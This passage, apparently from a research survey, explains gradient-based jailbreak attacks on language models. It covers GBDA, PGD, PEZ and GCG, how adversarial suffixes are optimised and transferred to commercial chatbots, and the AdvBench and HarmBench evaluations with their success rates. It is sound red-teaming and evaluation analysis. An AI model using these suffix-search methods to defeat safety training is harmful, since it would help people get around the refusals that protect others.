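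The fluency penalty makes a visible difference. In one example, the original news item reports that the European Commission is about to approve accession talks with Turkey. Without the penalty, GBDA produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the penalty, its version mentions a "eurozone Union" and accession talks with Barcelona. This second version uses real words but doesn't preserve the original meaning.

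### Drawing real text

After the last gradient step, GBDA drops the mixtures and draws real tokens from $P_\Theta$. Some draws may fail even when the optimisation has gone well, because the loss was computed on mixtures. The attack therefore draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one the classifier misclassifies.

Each draw also has to work as an attack after it is converted into ordinary text. A draw might contain the pieces "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the classifier's tokeniser splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y", so the classifier receives different tokens from those in the draw. Guo and colleagues report a token error rate of around 2% and found that it hardly affected the results. Their code converts every draw to text and back before checking the label, so the published accuracies already include the effect of these errors.

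### Results on classifiers

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. In the white-box test, they optimised against a BERT classifier. In the transfer test, they optimised against GPT-2 and then tried up to 1,000 draws from the optimised distribution on BERT. The similarity scores in the table come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which BERT-Attack and TextFooler also use.

| | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
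|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before attack | 95.1% | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| After GBDA, white-box | 2.5% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| After GBDA, transfer from GPT-2 | 8.8% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| After BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 5.1% | 11.4% |
| Queries, GBDA transfer | 107 | 43 | 116 |
| Queries, BERT-Attack | 213 | 273 | 454 |
| Similarity, GBDA white-box | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Similarity, GBDA transfer | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
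| Similarity, BERT-Attack | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

GBDA's white-box results are clearly stronger than BERT-Attack's, as expected from an attack that can use gradients. Its narrower lead in transfer is less certain. The BERT-Attack figures are identical to those Li and colleagues published for classifiers with slightly different starting accuracies, such as 94.2% on AG News. Guo and colleagues probably took the figures from that paper. If so, the two attacks were tested on different classifiers, and a difference of 1.8 points on AG News is weak evidence that GBDA transfers better.

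The query counts also leave out most of GBDA's work, because they include only the draws tried on BERT. Before trying any, the attack runs 1,000 samples forwards and backwards through GPT-2. Guo and colleagues put the total time at about 20 seconds per text, similar to BERT-Attack's. On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, GBDA needed 37 or 133 queries, depending on which sentence it changed, while BERT-Attack needed 19 or 44.

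GBDA's more important advantage in transfer is that it needs only the target's final label, whereas BERT-Attack needs its scores. The same matrix can also be used against several targets. Samples from matrices optimised on GPT-2 reduced the accuracy of ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers on IMDB to between 12.1% and 17.4%. BERT-Attack's texts transferred much less well between film-review classifiers, but that test used only one altered version of each review, while GBDA could keep drawing samples until one worked.

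A weaker similarity penalty makes transfer easier. Guo and colleagues tried $\lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}$ at 10, 20 and 50 on AG News. At higher values, the attack changed the text less but needed more queries to lower the target model's accuracy to the same level. The settings with the highest success rates therefore tend to preserve meaning least.

The similarity scores are weak evidence of whether the meaning survives. GBDA's transferred AG News texts score only 0.69, which is lower than Chiang and Lee's news items scored after random word swaps. Guo and colleagues report no human ratings. In one of their MNLI examples, the first sentence says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values, and the second says there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water. The classifier correctly calls this a contradiction. GBDA changes "no" to "varying", and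 the classifier changes its answer to entailment, meaning that the first sentence implies the second. But the new word removes the contradiction, so the classifier was right to drop its first answer.

### From rewriting a text to adding a suffix

GBDA became a jailbreaking baseline when the GCG paper adapted it for comparison. The request $r$ stays unchanged, and $\Theta$ describes only the suffix after it. The margin loss gives way to the loss on the affirmative target $x^\star$:

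$$\min_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi} \sim \tilde{P}_\Theta}\big[-\log p(x^\star \mid r, \mathbf{e}(\tilde{\pi}))\big]$$

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) uses the now-standard setup of 20 suffix tokens and 500 optimisation steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the attack adjusts 640,000 scores.

This formula has no fluency or similarity penalty, and the baseline probably has none either. In *HarmBench*, a standard test of jailbreaks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe their GBDA as a version that follows the GCG paper and optimises an adversarial suffix with the Gumbel-softmax. They mention neither penalty. They also distinguish jailbreaks, which may use any input, from older attacks, which had to preserve meaning. The fluency penalty could carry over to jailbreaking, but the similarity penalty could not in its original form,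 because a suffix that starts from random tokens has no original to resemble.

Other descriptions of GBDA are less clear on this point. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the full objective with both penalties, and *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* mentions BERTScore as one of GBDA's constraints, although its experiments optimise a suffix. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) provides the best indirect evidence. It reports that none of GBDA's attacks on four chat models succeeded after a perplexity filter was applied, which would be surprising if a fluency penalty had shaped the suffixes.

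If the penalties are missing, the baseline keeps GBDA's optimiser but not its purpose, which was to rewrite a text while keeping it readable and faithful to the original. A closer adaptation would rewrite the request's own tokens and keep both penalties. The baseline's results can't show how well that would work, but they probably don't understate GBDA's raw success rate, since each penalty makes the search optimise for something other than attack success.

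That success rate is low. Turbal and colleagues tested GBDA on 48 requests and compared it with sending the same requests unmodified. GBDA succeeded on two fewer requests against Llama-3-8B, two more against Qwen-2.5-7B, one more against Mistral-7B and the same number against Llama-3-70B. With so few requests, these differences are indistinguishable from no effect. GBDA may have done worse because each attack had at most an hour and the models were compressed to 4-bit form. The compression seems to have hurt GCG badly, since GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B was 0% with it and 25% without.

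### Good mixtures and good strings

The usual explanation for this weakness is that GBDA finds good mixtures of tokens, which need not lead to good strings. Turbal and colleagues argue that continuous attacks in general lose the precision gained during optimisation when they turn the result back into tokens, but they do not measure this loss separately.

For example, suppose the suffix is one token long, embeddings are single numbers, and the loss is $(x - 1.5)^2$. "Red" is at 1.0, "blue" at 2.0 and "green" at 1.6. An equal mixture of "red" and "blue" sits at 1.5 and has a loss of zero, so an optimiser that works on mixtures can stop there. But sampling from that mixture gives "red" or "blue", each with a loss of 0.25. The best real token is "green", with a loss of 0.01.

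The noise in GBDA partly counters this. At a low temperature, almost every sample is close to a single token, so the loss would reflect how badly "red" and "blue" do on their own. But at a temperature of 1, many samples are still mixtures. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that nothing in the Gumbel-softmax pushes the underlying probabilities $\pi_i$ towards a single token, even when individual samples are nearly discrete. The attack can therefore end with several tokens still likely at each position. GBDA draws each position separately, so this uncertainty compounds. If the best token at each of 20 positions has a probability of 0.9, the chance of drawing all 20 is only about 12%. Drawing more samples helps only if the favoured tokens form a good string.

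This problem was probably smaller for classifiers, because there the search starts with 84% or 99% of the probability on real tokens that form a sensible text, and a few changes are often enough. A random suffix doesn't start as sensible text, and it must raise the probability of a whole opening phrase.

Geisler and colleagues provide the best test of the explanation, because their attack also optimises mixtures. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops the noise and the softmax and adjusts the token weights directly. After each step it moves them to the nearest valid set, one with no negative weights and a total of 1. For example, if a step takes three weights to 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1, the nearest valid set is 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The third weight is now exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. In one run on the chat model Falcon 7B Instruct, this cut the number of tokens with nonzero weight from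 about 65,000 per position to about 10. A further step, the entropy projection, pushes the weights closer to a single token. After every step, PGD also takes the token with the highest weight at each position, tests the resulting string on the model and keeps the best string so far.

On Vicuna 1.3 7B, with 60 seconds of compute per request, PGD succeeded 87% of the time, GCG 83% and GBDA 40%, as measured by checking the replies for fixed phrases. PGD and GBDA ran at almost the same speed, 28 and 29 steps a second, so the number of steps does not explain PGD's higher success rate. Geisler and colleagues report that GCG was sometimes slightly better than PGD under a stricter judge. Even so, PGD works on mixtures of tokens and can come close to GCG, which searches over real tokens, so mixtures alone cannot account for GBDA's failures.

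The same experiments suggest that forcing the weights towards single tokens matters less than the usual explanation implies. Adding the entropy projection lowered PGD's average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of PGD's lead over GBDA to its relaxation, which adjusts the weights directly instead of through the Gumbel-softmax. One possible reason is that GBDA scales each token's gradient by that token's current weight, as the formula above shows, so tokens with little weight get small gradients. PGD does not apply this scaling. GBDA's optimiser, Adam, partly offsets the effect by enlarging small gradients.

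The comparison does not isolate the effect of the relaxation, however, because PGD also returns to its best string when it stops making progress and sometimes reuses strong strings it found for other requests. Geisler and colleagues did not test the attack without these aids. They also kept the basic projection, which already eliminates most tokens, so their experiment does not show how PGD would perform with no pressure towards real tokens.

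PEZ (Wen et al., 2023) offers another test of the explanation. It keeps a continuous vector for each position but runs the model on the nearest token embedding. It computes the gradient at that embedding and applies it to the continuous vector. Suppose "cat" is at 1.0, "dog" is at 2.0 and the vector is at 1.4. PEZ runs the model with "cat". If the gradient update moves the vector to 1.6, the next run uses "dog". Small steps can therefore add up to a change of token, which they cannot do if the attack rounds the vector itself each time.

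PEZ runs the model only on real tokens, never on mixtures, so it can't settle on a mixture that scores well but yields a poor string. Yet it did hardly better than GBDA in the GCG paper's tests, which shows that running the model on real tokens at every step is not enough to make a gradient attack work. Mixtures may still be a cause of GBDA's poor results, because PEZ has a different mismatch that could explain its own. It computes the gradient at one point and applies it to a vector at another.

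The difficulty of the target also matters. Geisler and colleagues tried a harmless task as well, in which the system prompt forbids Vicuna to use a certain word and the attack tries to make the reply start with that word. PGD succeeded almost every time within 100 seconds and reached GBDA's level of performance 26 times faster. On the jailbreaking task, GBDA barely gave the target phrase a meaningful probability on any model, and on Llama 3 and Gemma the probability was too low to appear on the plots.

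Tuning may also explain some of GBDA's poor record. Its 40% on Vicuna is ten times the 4% that the GCG paper reports for a Vicuna model of the same size. Geisler and colleagues tried 256 configurations of GBDA on Vicuna, half of them with an annealing schedule from earlier work, and only 128 of PGD. Guan, a Harvard student, reports in a course project that a Gumbel-softmax version of GCG ran 43 times faster than the original. The project was small and the result concerns speed, but it is another sign that the Gumbel-softmax can be useful against chat models when the rest of the attack suits it.

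## GCG: searching for an adversarial suffix

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) improves an adversarial suffix one token at a time. Like the jailbreaking version of GBDA, it uses gradients to lower the loss on the affirmative target, but it runs the model only on real tokens instead of mixtures of them. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, tests a random sample of these on the model, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

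Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of earlier methods. They suspect that previous attacks of this kind did so badly because researchers were still thinking in terms of classifiers, where an edit must not change the text's true label and adding junk tokens would prove little. Attacks that use harmful requests don't have this constraint, because an aligned model should refuse such a request whatever the user adds to it. Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues, whose text attacks on Vicuna had mostly failed, conjectured that stronger ones would succeed.

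### HotFlip, universal triggers and AutoPrompt

GCG's way of using the gradient comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the token itself and 0 for all the others. Multiplying this vector by the model's table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector too. The entry for token $v$ at position $i$ is

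$$g_{i,v} = \mathbf{e}(v)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathbf{e}(v)$ is the embedding of $v$ and the second factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding now at position $i$. If the current token there is $a$, the estimated effect of replacing it with $b$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i: a \to b}) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible swap at every position. Computing the effects exactly would take a separate forward pass for each swap.

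Ebrahimi and colleagues used the estimate to mislead classifiers that read text character by character. HotFlip looks for the character flips with the largest estimated increase in the loss on the correct label, using a beam search that keeps several partly edited texts at each step. In one example, it changes "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto's hundredth birthday, and the classifier relabels the item from world news to science and technology. On AG News, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. It did far worse when changing whole words under rules meant to preserve the meaning, producing only 41 adversarial film-review sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

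Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement that the added text make sense and looked for one string that would work on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch, shortlisted the best candidates for each position and scored these on the batch, working from left to right. Some of their triggers are a single word, such as "nobody". Placing it before the second sentence of SNLI pairs made one model label 99.43% of the entailments as contradictions. They found this trigger using two models, but it also cut a third model's accuracy on the same pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%. They trace such triggers to known biases in the dataset, which all three models had learned from. Shared training data is thus one reason a string found on one model may work on another.

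*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses the same method for a non-adversarial purpose, finding prompts that elicit knowledge already stored in models such as BERT. It takes one position in the prompt, uses the gradient to shortlist $k$ tokens for it, runs the model with each of them and keeps the best. Testing the candidates takes $k$ forward passes but corrects HotFlip's reliance on the gradient estimate. With the prompts found this way, RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy without further training, compared with 85.2% with a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand.

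AutoPrompt chooses which position to change before scoring any candidates. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), which uses AutoPrompt, picks the position at random. ARCA, the attack that *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) introduced, goes through the positions in turn. GCG shortlists tokens for every position and uses the exact scores to choose which position to change.

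### One step of the search

Each step of GCG has four parts:

1. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient $g_i$ for every position $i$ in the suffix.
2. For each position, the attack shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries in $g_i$.
3. It builds $B$ trial strings. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one change, for which the attack picks a position at random and then a random token from that position's shortlist.
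4. It computes the exact loss for every trial string, and the string with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

"Coordinate" in the method's name refers to a single position, and "greedy" means the attack takes the best swap available at each step. After each swap, the attack computes a new gradient because the old one was computed for a different string.

GCG shortlists candidate tokens at each position using $g_{i,b}$ alone. It does not need to subtract the entry for the current token, because that entry is the same for all candidates at that position. HotFlip has to subtract it because it uses the estimates to compare swaps at different positions, whereas GCG compares those swaps using exact losses.

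Suppose the request is for a poem, the harmless target is again "Sure thing", and the suffix is the two tokens "lamp river". The loss is 2.86. Let each embedding be a single number: "gladly" is 0.3, "moon" 0.6, "river" 0.9, "lamp" 1.0, "please" 1.8 and "kite" 2.9. The slope of the loss is −1 at the first position and 2 at the second, so with $k = 2$ the first shortlist has the two largest embeddings, "kite" and "please", and the second has the two smallest, "gladly" and "moon". The exact losses in the last column are invented.

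| Swap | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" to "kite" | −1.9 | 0.96 | 3.10 |
| "lamp" to "please" | −0.8 | 2.06 | 2.31 |
| "river" to "gladly" | −1.2 | 1.66 | 1.74 |
| "river" to "moon" | −0.6 | 2.26 | 2.40 |

The gradient ranks "kite" highest, but choosing it increases the loss. "Kite" is the candidate farthest from "lamp", and the gradient at "lamp" is a poor predictor of the loss at that distance. A greedy search that relied on these estimates would choose "kite". AutoPrompt would avoid this mistake, but if it had picked the first position, its best option would be "please". Suppose GCG's random batch contains "kite", "gladly" and "moon". GCG keeps "gladly", which makes the suffix "lamp gladly" and raises the probability of "Sure thing" from 5.7% to 17.6%.

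GCG samples uniformly from the shortlist, so it is no more likely to try the highest-ranked shortlisted token for a position than the lowest. The gradient only has to separate a few hundred plausible tokens from tens of thousands of poor ones. The published algorithm also accepts the best string it tries even if its loss is higher than the current suffix's, so the loss can rise between steps, but *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* ignores candidates that do not improve on the current loss.

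### What a run costs

Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, shortlists of 256, 512 trials per step and 500 steps. The 20 shortlists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, or 0.8% of the roughly 640,000 possible swaps. Each step tries at most a tenth of the shortlisted swaps. The algorithm draws the 512 trials independently, so some repeat, and about 487 are distinct on average. Over 500 steps, the attack computes 512 × 500 = 256,000 exact losses and 500 gradients, and makes at most 500 swaps, an average of 25 per position.

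Nearly all of GCG's compute goes to calculating exact losses. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) puts the budget at 513,000 model evaluations over two models, which matches 256,000 trials plus 500 gradient passes on each. The paper estimates that GCG therefore takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models. Each evaluation takes less compute than an ordinary chat query, though, because the model generates no reply.

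GCG's reported running times vary with the model and the setup. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduces a rival attack called PAIR, measured 1.8 hours per request and 72 GB of memory against Vicuna on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports about 10 minutes per request on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), finding a separate suffix for each of 100 requests took 18 to 24 A100-hours per model, or 11 to 14 minutes per suffix.

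### One suffix for many requests and models

A suffix that GCG has optimised for one request may do nothing for the next. To avoid a new search each time, Zou and colleagues also look for a universal suffix $p$, one that works on many requests at once:

$$\min_{p}\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j\big(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p\big)$$

Here $x^{(j)} \,\|\, p$ is request $j$ followed by the suffix, and $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the loss on that request's affirmative target. The step is the same as before, except that the attack sums the gradients over the requests to make the shortlists and sums the losses to choose the best candidate.

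The attack clips each request's gradient to a length of 1 before adding the gradients together. Otherwise, a request with a much larger gradient than the others could fill the shortlists with tokens that help only with that request.

The attack first optimises the suffix for a single request, and adds another only once the suffix works on all the requests it already has. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for the whole set from the beginning, but they do not test why. One plausible reason is that a random suffix is far from working on any request, so changes that improve it for different requests tend to conflict, whereas a suffix that already works on a few is a useful starting point.

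The sum can also run over several models. A one-hot gradient has one entry per token in the vocabulary, so gradients from different models can be added if the models share a tokenizer, as the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna do. Those two models have embeddings of different lengths, so an attack that optimised embeddings directly could not combine them so easily.

With 25 requests, each trial string needs 25 forward passes per model, or 12,800 a step, though the early steps need fewer. In *Sockpuppetting*, a universal suffix took 4 to 6 A100-hours, roughly 17 to 33 times as much GPU time as a suffix for one request, but between a sixth and a third as much as 100 separate suffixes. The attacker can then reuse the universal suffix without further search.

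Some of the suffixes contain recognisable fragments of ordinary language, while others make no evident sense. Zou and colleagues describe one that included what was nearly an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure". It seemed to them that such structure appears more often when the search covers several requests and models.

### AdvBench

Existing adversarial benchmarks tested tasks such as sentiment analysis, so Zou and colleagues made their own, AdvBench. It contains 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, and 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions. An attack on a string succeeds if the model outputs it exactly, which tests how precisely an attacker can control the output. An attack on a behaviour succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which is closer to what an actual attacker would want.

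A language model wrote most of the strings and behaviours. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours themselves, then showed an uncensored version of Vicuna five of these at a time and had it write ten more each time. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) counts 520 behaviours in the released set and describes them as hand-curated, which fits poorly with that account.

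This way of writing them may explain why the behaviours are so repetitive. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* found many duplicates and used a subset of 50 instead. That subset was still the main test set in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), 18% of the behaviours in JailbreakBench, a later benchmark, come from AdvBench.

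Many of the behaviours are also a weak test of harm. Mazeika and colleagues took 20 at random, searched Google for up to ten minutes on each, and found a page that did what the request asked for half of them. A jailbreak on such a request shows that the refusal failed, but gives the attacker little that was hard to find. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* also points out that developers can train on openly released prompts, which raises a model's score without making it more robust. Because AdvBench has been public for some time, a recent model that refuses all its requests may only have learned to recognise them.

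### Results on the attacked models

Zou and colleagues first attacked Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat with full access to each. For the first two columns of the table, they ran a separate search for each of 100 strings and 100 behaviours. For the last two columns, they optimised one suffix on 25 behaviours and tried it on 100 new behaviours. All figures are success rates.

| | Exact strings | Individual behaviours | Universal suffix, 25 training behaviours | Universal suffix, 100 new behaviours |
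|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna-7B** | | | | |
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat** | | | | |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The methods that score real candidate strings did far better than GBDA and PEZ, but they also used more compute. Every method ran for 500 steps, and GBDA and PEZ worked on 16 strings in parallel. If each string took one forward and one backward pass per step, GBDA and PEZ each made 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes, while GCG made 256,000 forward passes. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, GBDA and PEZ each used less than a tenth of GCG's compute. But GCG stayed well ahead of GBDA when Geisler and colleagues gave both the same time per request,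 so the extra compute probably does not explain the whole gap.

The comparison with AutoPrompt is closer to a controlled experiment, because the two methods share the loss, the shortlist size and the number of trials. The results on individual behaviours are inconclusive, since both methods nearly always succeeded on Vicuna, and GCG's lead of 11 percentage points on Llama-2, over 100 requests, could be partly luck. The gap is much clearer for exact strings, where GCG succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. A mediocre search can often produce an affirmative opening, which is short and natural for a chat model to write, but a better search is needed to produce an arbitrary string of 16 tokens, the average length in AdvBench.

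Zou and colleagues attribute GCG's lead over AutoPrompt to its choosing among swaps at all positions, but the shared settings may also have contributed. A shortlist of 256 tokens at a single position allows only 256 different swaps, so if AutoPrompt really ran 512 trials per step, at least half of them were repeats, while nearly all of GCG's were distinct. GCG therefore tested about twice as many distinct candidates with the same number of forward passes. A fairer test would have given AutoPrompt a longer shortlist.

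Surprisingly, suffixes that GCG tailored to individual requests succeeded 56% of the time on Llama-2, while one universal suffix succeeded on 84% of held-out requests. The paper does not explain why. The universal search may benefit from using far more compute on its one suffix and from checking that the suffix works before adding another request, whereas the individual search is guided only by the loss. Chance may matter too. The 56% is an average over 100 separate searches, but the 84% comes from a single suffix, and another run might have produced a much better or worse one.

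These numbers also depend on how the judge counted successes. Zou and colleagues say that deciding whether a reply is a reasonable attempt may take human judgement, but the automatic check associated with their work only looks for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* compared that check with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. The check matched the majority vote on 80% of the replies, counted 23% of the failures as jailbreaks and missed 16% of the real jailbreaks.

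Those error rates cannot hold for every attack. If the judge had counted 23% of all failures as successes, GBDA would have scored around 23% on Llama-2, but it scored 0%. When an attack barely affects a model, the model refuses in its usual words, which the check catches. Errors become likely when an attack disturbs the reply without producing an answer, as Chouldechova and colleagues suspect GCG's suffixes do. The high scores in the table are therefore less reliable than the low ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs on 50 AdvBench behaviours, GCG scored 90% on Vicuna when judged by keywords and 34% when judged by a model applying the StrongREJECT criteria.

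Both target models were small. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found lower success on larger models, though the three models they tested also came from different developers.

### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

The suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights Zou and colleagues could not see, and this result drew the most attention. They made three universal suffixes, all from the same 25 behaviours. Two came from separate runs on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and the third came from a run that added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They tested the suffixes on 388 other behaviours. The models in the table are long out of date, so the figures show what was possible in 2023.

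| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request asking for a "Sure, here's" opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
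| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures, in the last row, are for an ensemble that tries four suffixes on each request, three short ones and a long one that joins them, and counts a success if any of them works. On GPT-4, at least one of the four worked for 46.9% of requests, while the best single suffix worked for 34.5%. The ensemble figure is relevant to an attacker who can try again, but the single-suffix rows are the right ones for comparing suffixes or comparing GCG with a method that gets one attempt.

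If the suffixes had succeeded on GPT-4 independently of one another, their separate success rates would imply an ensemble score of up to 77% over four attempts. The actual score was 30 points lower, so the suffixes must have tended to succeed on the same requests, which were evidently much easier to get GPT-4 to answer than the others.

PaLM-2's replies varied from one try to the next, so Zou and colleagues checked eight for each suffix and counted the attack as successful if any of the eight succeeded. This allowed up to 32 replies per request in the ensemble. If all requests were equally hard and the replies independent, the 36.1% success rate for one suffix would correspond to only about 5.4% per reply. The PaLM-2 column is not comparable with the others because the GPT and Claude models ran with settings that made their replies deterministic.

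The attack succeeded against Claude 2 on only 2.1% of requests, or 8 out of 388. The paper also shows Claude 2 answering a harmful request after the researchers had manually prepared it with a word game, so the suffix alone did not produce that answer. They suspect that a separate content filter in Claude's chat interface also blocked some attempts.

Rewording requests by hand also raised the GPT-3.5 figure. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request, leaving the suffix in place, and got nearly all of them to work. The wording of the request evidently matters along with the suffix. The researchers report no test of the reworded requests without the suffix, so it is unclear how much the suffix still contributed.

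The paper's text and tables differ on some of these results. For GPT-3.5, the introduction gives a success rate of up to 84% and a later overview gives 87.9%, while the table has 86.6%. For GPT-4, the overview gives 53.6% and another passage "over 50%", but the table has 46.9%. The text also gives both 55% and 57% for exact strings on Llama-2, and names three source models in one place and four in another. It twice states that GCG uniformly outperformed the other methods, although AutoPrompt matched it at 98% on new behaviours for Vicuna. Most of these differences are minor, but the GPT-4 figures differ on whether the attack worked on more than half of the requests. A later paper, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, gives success above 80% on transfer targets, which among these commercial models is true only of GPT-3.5.

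Transfer between open models was also uneven. Zou and colleagues report success rates close to 100% on several models they had not optimised against, but a much lower rate on ChatGLM-6B. Jain and colleagues optimised their suffixes on the 7B versions of Vicuna and Guanaco and got success rates of 70% on Falcon-7B, but only 12% on MPT-7B and 4% on ChatGLM-6B.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked so much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2 because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's replies. Vicuna is in that sense a partial copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image models has shown that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its copies. If this explanation is right, the low rates on newer models may be due more to the choice of source model than to better safety training. They propose testing the idea with similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In a first step toward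 such a test, suffixes from Llama models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better on average than the others, but an average over many targets does not show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

The table contains another hint that the source models matter. The one suffix optimized with Guanaco added had a 37.6% success rate on Claude 1, compared with 2.6% for the better of the two Vicuna suffixes. But this is a single suffix, and it did slightly worse on GPT-4, so the difference may come from that particular string.

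Longer optimisation did not always improve transfer. In the run on four models, the loss fell steeply during the first half of the 500 steps and then levelled off. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half but declined in the second, which Zou and colleagues interpreted as a sign of overfitting. The early swaps probably exploit something that many chat models have in common. Once those gains run out, the search can lower the loss further only by fitting details of the four models used in the optimisation, and this may make the suffix less effective on other models. The curves come from a single run, so they don't show how often this happens. But for the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues had taken the suffix with the lowest loss from each 500-step run, which may not have been the one that transferred best.

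## HarmBench: the attacks under one test

The team that designed GCG also measured its 2023 success rates. It wrote the requests, ran the rival methods and decided which replies counted as successes. Other teams tested their own attacks in much the same way. Mazeika and colleagues compared ten such papers and found at least nine different test set-ups, so the published rates could not show which attack was strongest. Their benchmark, HarmBench, runs 18 attacks against 33 models under one set of rules. The results below cover the 29 models that work with text alone and leave out the four that accept images.

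### What the benchmark holds fixed

HarmBench contains 510 behaviours. Of these, 200 are "standard" requests, which are short and self-contained like those in AdvBench, and 100 are "contextual" requests, each with a background passage that the answer must use. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 110 involve an image. Mazeika and colleagues also counted the distinct behaviours in earlier datasets, treating rewordings of a request as one. AdvBench lists 500 behaviours but has only 58 by this count. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, found 24 questions about bombs in AdvBench. A suffix that works on one of these will probably work on many of the others, so a success rate on 100 AdvBench requests represents far fewer than 100 independent tests.

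Every model writes 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same reply each time. Earlier papers used different reply lengths. Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length alone could change an attack's success rate by up to 30% when researchers judged success by checking for refusal phrases. One likely reason is that a short limit can cut off a reply before the refusal appears, so the check counts it as a success.

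The benchmark also fixes how to count several attempts at the same request. For behaviour $y$, attack $g$ and model $f$, the success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f_T(x_i), y\right)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the inputs the attack produces for that behaviour, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply of $T$ tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the judge accepts the reply and 0 if not. If an attack produces five inputs and one of them works, it scores 20% on that behaviour. Under the rule that any success counts, it would score 100%. Averaging removes the advantage of having more tries, though it also understates what a patient attacker could achieve.

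The judge is a version of Llama 2 13B Chat that Mazeika and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. They repeated the training 15 times, each time adding replies on which the two models had disagreed. The finished judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 using the prompt from the PAIR paper and 69.9% for the refusal-phrase check used with AdvBench. Because the judge's weights are public and fixed, other researchers can get the same verdicts years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw a commercial model.

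Mazeika and colleagues then tested the judges on three kinds of difficult reply: ones that refuse at first and then comply, harmless paragraphs on other subjects, and harmful answers to a different request. The phrase check classified 45%, 28% and 35% of these correctly, and the trained judge 96%, 98% and 93%.

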